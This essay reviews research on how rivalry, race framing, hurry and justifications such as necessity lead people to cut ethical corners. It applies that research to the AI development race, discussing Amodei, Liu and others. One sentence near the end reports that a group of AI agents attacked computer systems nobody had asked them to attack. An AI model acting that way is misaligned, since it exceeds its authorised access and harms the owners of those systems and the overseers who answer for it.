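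Bartoš, in *The Untrustworthy Evidence in Dishonesty Research*, analysed 286 statistical tests from 99 articles on dishonesty and estimated that few of the results would replicate. Of the 61 articles that reported several tests, 11 contained results that looked too good to be true. An unplanned comparison within one experiment, like the one between Isler's winners and losers, is especially likely to mislead.

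### Rivalry and unethical behaviour

Companies in a race often know their competitors well, and their shared history can turn the competition into rivalry, in which more than the prize is at stake. A company with a rival cares who its opponent is, as well as how much that opponent threatens its chance of winning. According to *Whatever It Takes to Win* (Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues, 2016), rivalry tends to grow between competitors who are similar, meet often and have close contests. It can be one-sided, because it depends on how each competitor sees the other. A small laboratory might see a famous one as its rival while the famous one barely notices it.

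Kilduff and colleagues tested in four studies whether people behave worse towards rivals than towards other competitors. The first used records of 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, from 2002 to 2009, and counted teams from the same city as rivals. Referees give yellow cards for moderate offences, such as dangerous tackles and faked falls, and red cards for serious ones. Matches between rivals averaged 6.03 yellow cards, compared with 4.25 in other matches. They also averaged more red cards (0.50 compared with 0.33), but this difference was significant only after the researchers controlled for factors such as league standings, crowd size and the referee's usual strictness. In a separate analysis of individual players, the odds of getting a yellow card were 1.73 times as high against a rival.

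Only the football data in this research involve people who could physically injure someone, usually an opposing player. Referees might also be stricter in matches where they expect trouble.

For the second study, Kilduff and colleagues recruited 70 students at Ohio State University. Each student was given a supposed partner from the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, or from one of two other universities of similar standing. The partner had to choose between two options. One paid the partner 80 cents and the student 40 cents, and the other did the reverse. Only the student knew which was which, and could send the partner either a true or a false message about which option paid the partner more. Half of the students with a Michigan partner lied, compared with 12% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much the students disliked the other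 university and how much they thought was at stake. However, the result rests on few people, because only 17 students lied after the researchers excluded five suspicious students.

In the third study, 101 adults imagined they owned a car dealership and were selling used equipment to a competitor called Jamie. Some read that they and Jamie had been evenly matched competitors for 20 years, and others that Jamie had only recently opened a dealership. All had another offer of $25,000 for the equipment and earned a larger bonus if they got more from Jamie. They knew Jamie would not find out the size of the other offer. In their opening messages, 56% of those facing the longtime rival deceived Jamie about that offer, compared with 33% of the others.

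People facing a rival were hardly more likely to state a false figure (28% against 24%). The overall difference in deception came almost entirely from vaguer claims, such as calling the existing offer "very good" or hinting at several buyers. If developers behave the same way, rivalry might lead a company to exaggerate its product's safety before it leads anyone to falsify a test result.

In the fourth study, 243 adults imagined the same negotiation with someone from their own lives, and no money depended on any of their answers. Among those who thought of a personal rival, 47% used deception, compared with 25% of those who thought of a competitor who was not a rival and 19% of those who thought of an acquaintance. The last two figures did not differ significantly, which fits the small average effect of competition that Huber and colleagues found. On a separate questionnaire about dirty tricks,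 however, people were somewhat more willing to use them against an ordinary competitor than against an acquaintance, and most willing against a rival.

Using personal rivals also helps separate rivalry from group loyalty, which could have affected the footballers and the students.

### Why rivalry might have this effect

Kilduff and colleagues propose that competing against a rival makes people more likely to act unethically. In their account, the contest puts a person's self-worth and status at stake, so people concentrate on outperforming the rival and pay less attention to how they do it.

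Ratings from the fourth study fit this chain. On seven-point scales, people who had thought of a rival tied their self-worth more closely to the outcome than people who had thought of a non-rival competitor (4.85 against 3.40). They were also more concerned about their status (4.71 against 3.16) and more focused on outperforming the other person (4.22 against 3.38). Self-worth and status concerns predicted deception only through this focus on outperforming. Participants did not find rivals more threatening than other competitors, so fear is a less likely explanation.

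The evidence for the order of these steps is weak, because participants answered the questions about self-worth, status and winning after writing their messages. Someone who had just decided to lie might have justified it by saying that winning mattered a great deal. To test the order, researchers could change how much people focus on outperforming their opponent and see whether deception changes too.

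The chain could also work without any loss of moral concern. If an engineer's pride depends on beating a particular laboratory, winning is worth more to them and G rises, while w stays the same. However, participants who focused on outperforming also tended to agree that they cared more about whether they won than how they won, which suggests rivalry also makes people give less weight to the means. The ratings cannot show how much each change contributed.

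### Taking risks against a rival

Rivalry may also make people take more risks with their own chances. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) examined decisions in American professional football from 2002 to 2010. After a touchdown, a team can try a one-point kick, which succeeded 98.6% of the time, or a riskier two-point play, which succeeded 45.7% of the time. The kick was therefore worth 0.99 points on average and the two-point play 0.91. After adjusting for the score, the time left and other features of the game, the researchers found that teams chose the two-point play after 6.7% of touchdowns against rivals and 4.9% against other opponents.

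Teams can also gamble on their fourth and last attempt to advance the ball by trying to keep possession instead of kicking it away. They did so 13.0% of the time against rivals and 12.1% against other teams. The effects of rivalry appeared only after To and colleagues accounted for differences between teams and between years. Gambles against rivals were no more likely to succeed than those against other teams.

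The researchers then tested the effect of rivalry in a laboratory at the University of Arizona, using students who felt strongly about both their university and its main rival, Arizona State. Each student played a card game against an actor who wore a hat from either Arizona State or the University of Colorado, which Arizona students do not consider much of a rival. Of the 32 cards, 30 were worth 10 points each, and the other two wiped out everything the student had earned in that round. Students could stop whenever they liked, and the player with the most points after five rounds won an extra dollar.

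The 137 students in the main analysis turned over about 20 cards a round against the apparent rival and 17 against the Colorado fan, excluding one round that the researchers had rigged to end early. Under the rules they were given, the expected score is highest at 10 or 11 cards, at about 47 points, and falls to 36 at 17 cards and 27 at 20. Both groups took too much risk, and those facing a rival took even more. As with the Norwegian students who bet when they should not have, the extra risk could not have been a sensible way to win.

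Students facing a rival thought more about possible gains and had a larger rise in heart rate, and both changes helped to account for the extra risk they took. Their heart rate rose by an average of about eight beats a minute from its resting level, compared with three in the other group.

Players in the card game bore any losses themselves, so this is evidence about private risk. In a real test programme, the same excitement could also endanger the neighbours if the engineers did not distinguish the risk to their own equipment from the risk to other people, but nobody has tested whether they would make that distinction.

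### When rivals watch each other

Rivalry can also restrain people. In *The brothers are watching*, Mo and Andiappan ran a preregistered experiment and three surveys of working professionals. People exposed to rivalry felt that their peers were watching them more closely, and those who felt watched cheated less at work. Rivalry increased this feeling more among employees who had a poor relationship with their supervisor.

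This does not necessarily contradict Kilduff and colleagues. The dealership owners in their study knew that Jamie would never learn the truth, so they had no reason to fear being caught. Rivals in the same office, by contrast, can see much of what the other does and may gladly report it.

Companies in a technology race usually see less of what the others are doing, especially if they work in secret. Even when a company can see a rival's practices, it has little reason to expose one that it follows too. But it may want to publicise an injury at the rival's test site, because the scandal could slow the rival down. Rivalry might therefore protect people who live near a test site if competitors can see the tests, but endanger them if the tests are hidden.

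### Harm to people outside the contest

Most of these studies measured lying, cheating or harm to the opponent. Misleading an opponent can help win a contest, whereas a developer usually injures its neighbours as a side effect of haste. If people mistreat rivals because they think only about winning, bystanders could suffer too, but there is little reason to expect this if the motive is hostility towards the rival. Dislike of the other university did not explain the Ohio State students' lies, which gives some support to the idea that they were focused on winning. The experiments with charitable donations come closer to measuring concern for outsiders, but keeping money from a charity is very different from injuring someone.

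Field data show that competition can lower the quality of work that others depend on. In a study of protein structures, Hill and Stein found that, among ordinary research groups alone, promising proteins were about 60% more likely than unpromising ones to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the promising ones more than two months faster, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The drop in quality was almost as large among projects led by the same scientist, so it does not come mainly from careless scientists choosing popular proteins.

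Hill and Stein also estimated the effect of competition using human proteins, which scientists are more likely to race to solve because they matter for medicine. Judging by their size, human proteins are no harder to solve than others, but scientists finished them about two months faster and did the work less well. Competition may not be the reason, since scientists might also hurry because doctors need the result.

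Other researchers bear much of the cost. About 35% of the ordinary groups' structures were too imprecise to meet a common standard for designing drugs. Later teams often repeat the work and recover most of the lost quality, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. This is evidence that competition makes people less careful, but hardly that it makes them less moral, because a scientist who publishes an imprecise structure may not have deceived anyone.

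Competition can also lead to deception that affects outsiders. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier research in which American liver-transplant centres that faced competition exaggerated how ill their patients were. Some admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily to move them up the waiting list. A single centre that did this would have pushed other centres' patients down the list. But because competing centres exaggerated too, the order ended up much as it would have been if everyone had been honest, and patients' health hardly suffered. By contrast, when a developer cuts corners, a competitor doing the same does nothing to protect the developer's neighbours.

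Research on car makers also links competition to pollution. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The researchers used measurements of actual emissions because Volkswagen had fitted its cars with devices that could detect a laboratory test and change how the car behaved. They measured competition by a company's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose.

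Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million car emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State. The garages could not compete on price, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed, and a satisfied driver might come back for years of repairs. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. One form of this fraud is to test a cleaner car in place of the customer's.

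Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars on emissions tests, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made less difference than the one before. Other differences between busy and quiet areas could in principle explain the higher pass rates, but competition had a larger effect on cars built before 1996, whose results were easiest to manipulate. Those cars had their exhaust measured directly, and mechanics could tamper with the measurement, while newer cars had an onboard computer that recorded faults.

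People who live and work near the roads breathe the extra pollution. This is a borderline case of local harm, because a mechanic may know which streets a customer uses but nobody can trace an illness to one car. Garages also compete for customers indefinitely rather than in a race. Their customers want the mechanic to cheat, whereas a rocket company's customers have no particular wish for it to endanger a town.

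New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most likely to become more lenient when they faced competition, and garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. This suggests that incentives drove much of the cheating, since there is no obvious reason why mechanics with loyal customers would care more about the people breathing the exhaust.

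## How calling work a race changes what people notice

A mechanic who passes a polluting car on its emissions test to keep a customer may know that the exhaust harms people. Calling work a race might keep the people who do it from thinking about the harm in the first place.

### Decision frames and ethical fading

A decision frame is a person's sense of what kind of decision they face, for example a business, technical or ethical one. The rocket engineers could see an unannounced test as a question about the schedule, about whether the engine will hold together, or about what they owe the people in the town. They would probably think of different facts in each case.

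Ethical fading, a term Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick introduced in 2004, happens when a person stops noticing the moral side of a decision and so needs no excuse. It differs from moral disengagement, in which a person sees the harm but uses a justification to remove the guilt. An engineer who is making an excuse thinks of the residents but tells herself that the country needs the engine, while one whose concern has faded doesn't think of them.

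Dennis Gioia described something like fading in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). Gioia coordinated recalls at Ford in the 1970s, read early reports of Pintos catching fire after rear-end collisions, and voted against recalling them. Before joining Ford and after leaving it, Gioia would have said the company had a duty to recall the car, but remembered no strong sense of an ethical question while working there. This is one person's memory of a decision that later looked terrible, and remembering it this way may also make Gioia seem less at fault.

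Researchers could tell fading from excuse-making by asking engineers, before they decide, to list everything they are considering. The question would not mention the residents. Some engineers would first read that they are in a race, and others would read about the same project without the word. If calling the work a race causes fading, fewer engineers in the first group should list the residents. If it supplies an excuse, about as many should list them in both groups, but more in the first group should add a reason why the danger is acceptable.

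People may also leave a harm off a list because it seems too obvious to mention, or because they don't want it in writing. A later memory test would help, since an engineer who noticed the town in the briefing but left it off the list should still remember it. Writing the list could also make people think harder, so some engineers should decide without writing one. Tenbrunsel and Messick attribute ethical fading partly to self-deception, which is harder to test for. Someone may avoid thinking about the residents because they suspect where the thought would lead, and a list can't clearly show whether that person noticed the harm.

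### The same game under two names

*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) provides the best-known evidence that a name can change behaviour. Stanford students and Israeli pilots played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, choosing each time whether to cooperate or defect. The rules and payoffs were the same for everyone, but half heard it called the Wall Street Game and half the Community Game (the pilots heard Hebrew equivalents).

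*Paper - The name of the game* (2012), a blogger's notes on the study, reports that first-round cooperation was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher when the game was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game. Cooperation fell in later rounds as players responded to defection by defecting themselves, but it stayed higher in the Community Game. Most people who played the Wall Street version also finished with fewer points, according to a Mitchell Hamline law school teaching note (2024).

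The researchers also asked people who knew the players, such as dormitory assistants and flight instructors, to predict who would cooperate. Their predictions were no use, and even when they considered both names for the game, they expected cooperation to differ by only 15 to 20 points. Managers who make the same mistake may blame careless work on careless people and overlook the effect of what they call the project.

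*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) reproduced the basic result in Sweden, where people cooperated more when a game was called the "Community Game" than when it was called the "Stock Market Game". But the difference vanished when only one of the two players controlled their own move, and when the players moved one after the other. If the market name had made people care less about the other player, it should have reduced cooperation in those versions too, so it seems instead to have changed what players expected from each other.

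This suggests that calling technology development a race may lead a company to expect its competitors to cut corners, and to cut corners in response. That would change the company's beliefs about its rivals, not its moral concern. The games also had no bystanders. A player could hurt only the other player, who could hurt them back, whereas people living near a test site can't retaliate against the company.

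People also differ in how they frame decisions. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002), a review of experiments on shared resources, describes research in which people who mainly pursued their own gain judged behaviour by whether it worked, while cooperative people judged it by whether it was right. Advertising a project as a race might therefore attract people who already judge behaviour by whether it works.

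### When a fine makes an ethical decision a business one

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, studied a situation closer to local harm. Participants acted as managers of factories whose chimneys released toxic gas. The industry had agreed to limit emissions by running cleaning equipment, which cost money. Some managers faced no penalty for breaking the agreement, while others faced a small chance of inspection and a small fine.

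In two studies, managers cooperated less under the weak penalty than with no penalty. In the second study, those who faced a penalty were also more likely to call their choice a business decision and less likely to call it an ethical one. In Tenbrunsel and Messick's explanation, the penalty first affects which kind of decision people think they face. People who see a business decision then compare the fine with the cost of complying, while people who see an ethical one give little thought to the size of the fine.

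The two-company example shows how a penalty could backfire in this way. A company skips its precaution when 10 > 30 × (k + w), where k is the share of the harm that it pays for. With no liability and a w of 0.4, the right-hand side is 12, so the company takes the precaution. Suppose a new fine raises k to 0.1 but also leads the managers to see a business decision, so that w falls to 0.1. The right-hand side drops to 6, and the company skips the precaution. If the fine raised k to 0.3 instead, the company would take the precaution even with w at 0.1.

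No large direct replication of the emissions studies appears to exist. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) found a similar pattern in a field experiment at ten Israeli day-care centres. Six of them introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. But penalties can also strengthen a norm. In research on conservation, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate when a formal penalty existed.

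These experiments show that a feature of the situation can change what kind of decision people think they are making. None of them mentioned a race, but a race could plausibly have the same effect. It might draw managers' attention away from the neighbours more than a fine does, or less, because a fine gives managers an amount to compare with the cost of compliance, while a race gives them a competitor to beat.

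### Hurry and narrow goals

Races also put people in a hurry. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. The researchers had placed a man along the way, slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the 40 students in the analysis, 63% of those with time to spare offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who believed they were late.

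Some of the students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. Of these students, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those preparing to talk about jobs. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real effect. The sizes of the other differences are also uncertain, because only 8 students had time to spare and only 10 believed they were late. There appears to be no large preregistered replication.

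It is also unclear whether the hurried students failed to notice the man's need. In interviews afterwards, almost all mentioned that he might have needed help, but many had apparently not realized this as they walked by. Others arrived looking anxious, which suggests they had understood and felt torn between the man and the researcher who was waiting for them.

In *Failure to Help When in a Hurry*, Batson and colleagues (1978) tested whether hurried people fail to notice someone in need or notice but put another obligation first. They studied 40 students at the University of Kansas. Hurry greatly reduced helping among students who thought their errand was important to the researcher, but made little difference among those who thought it was not. If hurry simply kept people from noticing, the importance of the errand should have mattered less. Many of the students seem to have weighed one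 obligation against another. An engineer in a race might likewise know that the residents are there but decide that colleagues need the test more.

A narrow goal can stop experts from noticing things, even without much hurry. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) had 24 radiologists search lung scans for small growths, after inserting a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical growth. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, though eye tracking showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. The radiologists had no reason to expect a gorilla, whereas engineers usually know that there is a town near their test site. The engineers might still miss something new, such as a change in the wind.

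*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) extended the point to companies, blaming the Pinto's dangerous fuel tank partly on Ford's goal of quickly building a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000. The goal-setting researchers Locke and Latham replied that such cases are anecdotes whose outcomes could have many causes. The Pinto also had to compete with small imported cars, so we can't tell from this case how much the goal, the competition and the deadline each contributed.

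### The argument that race talk adds to the danger

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that describing AI development as a race is itself risky. They observed that people increasingly talk about AI as a race for strategic advantage, and accepted that this talk partly reflects real changes, including companies' competition for a small number of researchers and China's announced ambitions. Their argument therefore depends on the further claim that the talk has effects beyond those of the competition it describes.

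Calling AI work a race could change what people notice if they act on that description. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh described AI at the time as many competitions with changing leaders. According to the slides, a race to AGI might be different, with little room for more than one winner, and "beliefs matter" to whether such a race begins. If a government believes there is a single race to win, it has a reason to hurry that it would not have if it saw many small competitions.

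Race talk in one country also reaches its rival, which must then respond. Transformer reports an example from the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, held just as the United States released an AI plan whose first line declares a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, but it directly describes one country's race talk weakening advocates of caution in another.

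The last step in the argument is that a real race encourages developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and increases the risk of conflict. If this is right, people can reduce the danger by describing AI differently. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university's centre for security studies, similarly argues that describing AI development as a race creates incentives that conflict with safety and hides how much the work depends on supply chains and researchers that cross borders.

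The argument is most open to doubt where it moves from talk to behaviour. In the two-company example, skipping the precaution left a company 4 better off whatever its rival did, so neither would gain from caution even if both stopped using the word "race" and began to trust each other. Changing how they talk would have to change something else, such as how large they think the prize is or how much they think about the neighbours. It would have more effect where each side would gladly be cautious if it expected the other to be, because changing expectations would then be enough. The Swedish experiment suggests that labels change expectations more readily than they change other things.

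Race talk could also affect safety by making rules harder to pass, even if it doesn't change anyone's view of the technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians invoke the race with China to argue for light regulation. A developer that faces fewer rules has a lower k, and may cut corners whatever it thinks about the race.

### Experiments on race language about AI

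The direct test would be to tell some AI developers that they are in a race, describe the same work to others without mentioning a race, and record which harms each group brings up. No published experiment appears to have done this with developers or policymakers. Hill and Stein's survey of scientists varied whether the scientists had a competitor, but not what the work was called.

Two recent studies address related questions. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) covers technology professionals and the public, and identifies whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of three main debates about how to frame the technology. It maps the frames people use, not the effect of giving someone a particular frame. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a version of the AI race game with varied descriptions of each company's executive, but a language model's choices are poor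 evidence of what a human engineer would notice. In the human version, Fernández Domingos and Han presented the task to everyone as an AI race, so the effect of the label is unknown.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment that tested race messages in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Everyone read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read a news article urging heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read Elon Musk's warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or a similar warning from Stephen Hawking that appealed to common humanity.

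Only Musk's warning clearly changed opinions, cutting agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because all participants, including those who read no article, had just read that an arms race was under way. The experiment compared different messages about a race and had no group that was told nothing about one.

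Many Americans would enter an experiment already thinking of AI as a race. In a RAND survey, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. If people in a comparison group already think of AI as a race, the experiment will underestimate how the idea affects someone who has never heard it.

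Two opinion polls had conflicting results. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Afterwards, 33% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible. The reported increase was 14%, so the earlier figure was about 19% if that means percentage points. But in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters wanted stricter rules when made to choose, even if the United States might lose its lead.

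The results may differ because the Change Research question put safety and the race side by side, so nobody could overlook safety. That would fit the idea that calling work a race affects people partly by directing their attention. But the polls also had different sponsors and wording, and neither randomly assigned people to hear about a race. People who answer the same question twice, with an argument in between, may also guess which answer the pollster expects.

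### Talk of extinction and concern about immediate harms

Critics of AI companies have long suspected that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. If it does, talk of a race might also distract them from local harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the suspicion about extinction talk in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

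Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or benefits of AI. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first study, it made them rate AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing those harms, but in the third the increase was smaller and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

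Only one result, from the second study, supports the critics. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third study, which had 4,800 participants, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and far from significant. The drop in the second study was therefore probably due to chance, or at least depended on how the question was asked in that study.

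These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about a large danger makes them worry less about small ones. They are consistent with a message-testing study in which Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about harms close to their own lives, such as lost jobs.

A race frame could produce a different result from an extinction headline. People who read that AI is dangerous may be reminded of its other dangers, but people who are told they are in a race learn that slowing down is dangerous, which makes protecting the neighbours look like a harmful delay. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also weren't building anything or working to a deadline, so they could worry about every danger at once without giving anything up.

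Their questions would have hidden any fading. Asking someone to rate the impact of biased AI reminds them of the problem, much as an engineer who is asked about the residents can no longer overlook them. Asking people to list the problems with AI before they rated anything would have been a better test of what they notice by themselves.

Talk of extinction could also affect local harms indirectly by starting a race. A *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which the AI Now Institute excerpts, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete to control it. A reader who comes to think AI could end the world might decide that it must be built slowly, or that the right country must build it first. Hoes and Gilardi did not test which conclusion their readers drew.

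## Beliefs that harm is necessary or would happen anyway

Someone who decides that the right country must build AI first has noticed the danger and found a reason to accept it. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this moral disengagement. In his theory, people usually avoid harming others because they would feel guilty, but a suitable justification can remove the guilt. He listed eight ways people do this, including saying that the act serves a good cause, comparing it with something worse, spreading the responsibility among many people, and blaming the victim.

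A justification can be sound even if it removes guilt. Surgeons, for example, rightly feel no guilt about cutting into their patients. Whether a race has distorted a developer's judgement therefore depends on whether the justification is sound as well as on how the developer feels.

Developers in races often justify harm in two ways that are easy to confuse. The necessity belief is that they must accept a harm because losing the race would be worse. The replacement argument is that abstaining is pointless because someone else would do the same thing. In the inequality G > C + w × H, the necessity belief raises G, because the developer thinks winning would also prevent a disaster. The replacement argument lowers H, because a developer adds nothing to a harm that would happen anyway. An engineer who accepts either one could skip the warning and still care about the residents as much as before,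 so w would not change.

The two justifications also differ on how much the developer's choices matter. According to the necessity belief, they help decide who wins, but according to the replacement argument, the harm happens whatever the developer chooses.

### Two developers explain themselves

In September 2026, Liu Shengyu explained in a blog post the decision to keep building AI. Liu works at the Chinese company DeepSeek, writing kernels, which are low-level programs that make AI models run fast on their chips. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post, in which Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as Liu does within six months to a year. Liu makes the replacement argument that slacking off or sabotaging the work would be pointless, because "other companies' models would develop all the same" and end Liu's career anyway.

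Liu then gives the other kind of reason. Liu does not trust the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to supply the best AI openly and cheaply, and admits to being somewhat dramatic in saying that Anthropic's control of the best AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. DeepSeek publishes its models for others to use, and Liu hopes this will make it slightly less likely that a few companies keep the best AI for themselves.

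The two reasons are compatible, because Liu thinks the loss of jobs is inevitable but the control of AI is not. However, if DeepSeek could easily replace Liu, it would publish its models without him or her. In that case, the danger from Anthropic is a reason for DeepSeek to exist, but not much of a reason for Liu to work there.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should slow down. He wrote that deciding not to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian states, but that rushing to build it would be reckless. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, limiting the pace of progress within democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

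Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). If they slowed down more, he argues, those projects could pull ahead, take risks that American companies are avoiding, and become able to "militarily dominate democracies". The Chinese government called his slowdown plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

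### What the necessity belief assumes

To justify a particular harm by the necessity belief, a developer needs all of these claims to be true:

- A rival could win the race.
- The rival's victory would be much worse than the developer's own.
- Doing this harm makes the rival less likely to win.
- No less harmful step would help as much.
- The benefit is large enough to outweigh the harm.

Developers can be wrong about whether a rival could win, just as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey greatly overestimated their chance of losing out. The usual reply is that even a small chance of the wrong side winning justifies hurrying, because nobody can wait for certainty. Developers who reason this way should also count the chance that hurrying will provoke a conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to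 AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort while they still could.

The claim that the rival's victory would be much worse is hard to establish. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a country would be leading in, by how much and for how long. A better AI model does not produce military drones without minerals, factories and trained engineers. Someone who shares Amodei's view could answer that AI may become powerful enough to make up for a shortage of these. Bauschard replies that it is then unclear why the United States would still control the AI.

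Liu and Amodei also can't both be right about whose victory would be worse, even if both are sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Liu's employer benefits from Liu's view too. These financial interests are a reason to check both people's premises carefully, but they don't make the premises false.

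If a rival could win and its victory would be terrible, that shows the developer should stay in the race, but not that each harm it does along the way is necessary. A company might have to build a rocket engine before a dictatorship does and still have no need to test it without telling the nearby town. Amodei (2026) draws a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But Amodei also argues that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so developers have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to.

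People lose this distinction when they treat slowing down as all or nothing. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes a common argument in AI: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Amodei's condition contradicts the second step, because a country with a lead can slow down by the length of that lead whatever its rival does. It could use the time for the precautions that prevent the most harm per day of delay.

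Amodei had once been closer to the argument Thompson describes. Puel (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* that in January 2026 Amodei thought slowing AI down was basically impossible, because autocracies would carry on. The September essay gives two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Both reasons concern the danger of AI, not China's willingness to slow down. Amodei had apparently meant that the drawbacks of slowing down were too great, rather than that it couldn't be done, and those drawbacks seemed more acceptable once the danger looked greater.

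Less harmful steps might achieve as much. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers a test of sincerity based on this possibility. Someone who truly believed that both building AI and losing to China would be disastrous would at least bring up a treaty. Amodei passes this test because his plan includes coordination with China. The objection to treaties is that a government might secretly break one, and Amodei's essay treats the difficulty of checking compliance as a serious problem.

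Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, takes a more conditional view of whether racing is necessary in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland agree that China must not win, but disagree about how hard a country should try to avoid racing before it concludes that racing is necessary.

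### A warning that costs one day

Suppose the rocket company expects to finish its engine in 100 days, and its rival is equally likely to finish on any of the next 200 days. The company then has about a 50% chance of winning, and each day of delay lowers that chance by half a percentage point. The engineers believe the rival's victory would be as bad as 1,000 serious injuries. They could test the engine without warning the town, which would injure 20 people on average, or spend a day warning everyone, which would prevent those injuries.

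If the company gave up, it would lose its whole 50% chance of winning, which would add 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 expected injuries. The engineers therefore have a strong reason to stay in the race. But the warning would add only 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 expected injuries and prevent 20, so by their own belief they should give it. An engineer who defends the unannounced test by saying that losing would be 50 times as bad as the injuries is comparing those 20 injuries with the 1,000 from losing, instead of with the 5 from giving the warning.

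Adding up many such delays doesn't change the result of the comparison. Forty similar warnings would take 40 days and mean a loss of 20 percentage points, equal to 200 injuries, but they would prevent 800 injuries. If the engineers object that delays add up, they are right only about precautions that prevent little harm for the time they take.

The conclusion can change if the race is close. If the engineers knew that the rival would finish within a particular ten-day period around their own date, a day's delay would raise their chance of losing by 10 percentage points. That would be as bad as 100 injuries, so by this calculation they should skip the warning. They should also skip it in the original race if they thought losing would be as bad as 10,000 injuries, because a day's delay would then be as bad as 50. If they thought losing would mean human extinction, even an hour's delay might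 seem to matter more than the whole town. But people who think the stakes are that high should also count the chance that rushing causes the disaster, which is Amodei's reason for slowing down.

Many people would reject the calculation altogether when it requires a company to injure people who never agreed to the risk. They can still use the example to show that a harm is unnecessary, because in the original race the warning is the right choice even if only the total number of injuries matters.

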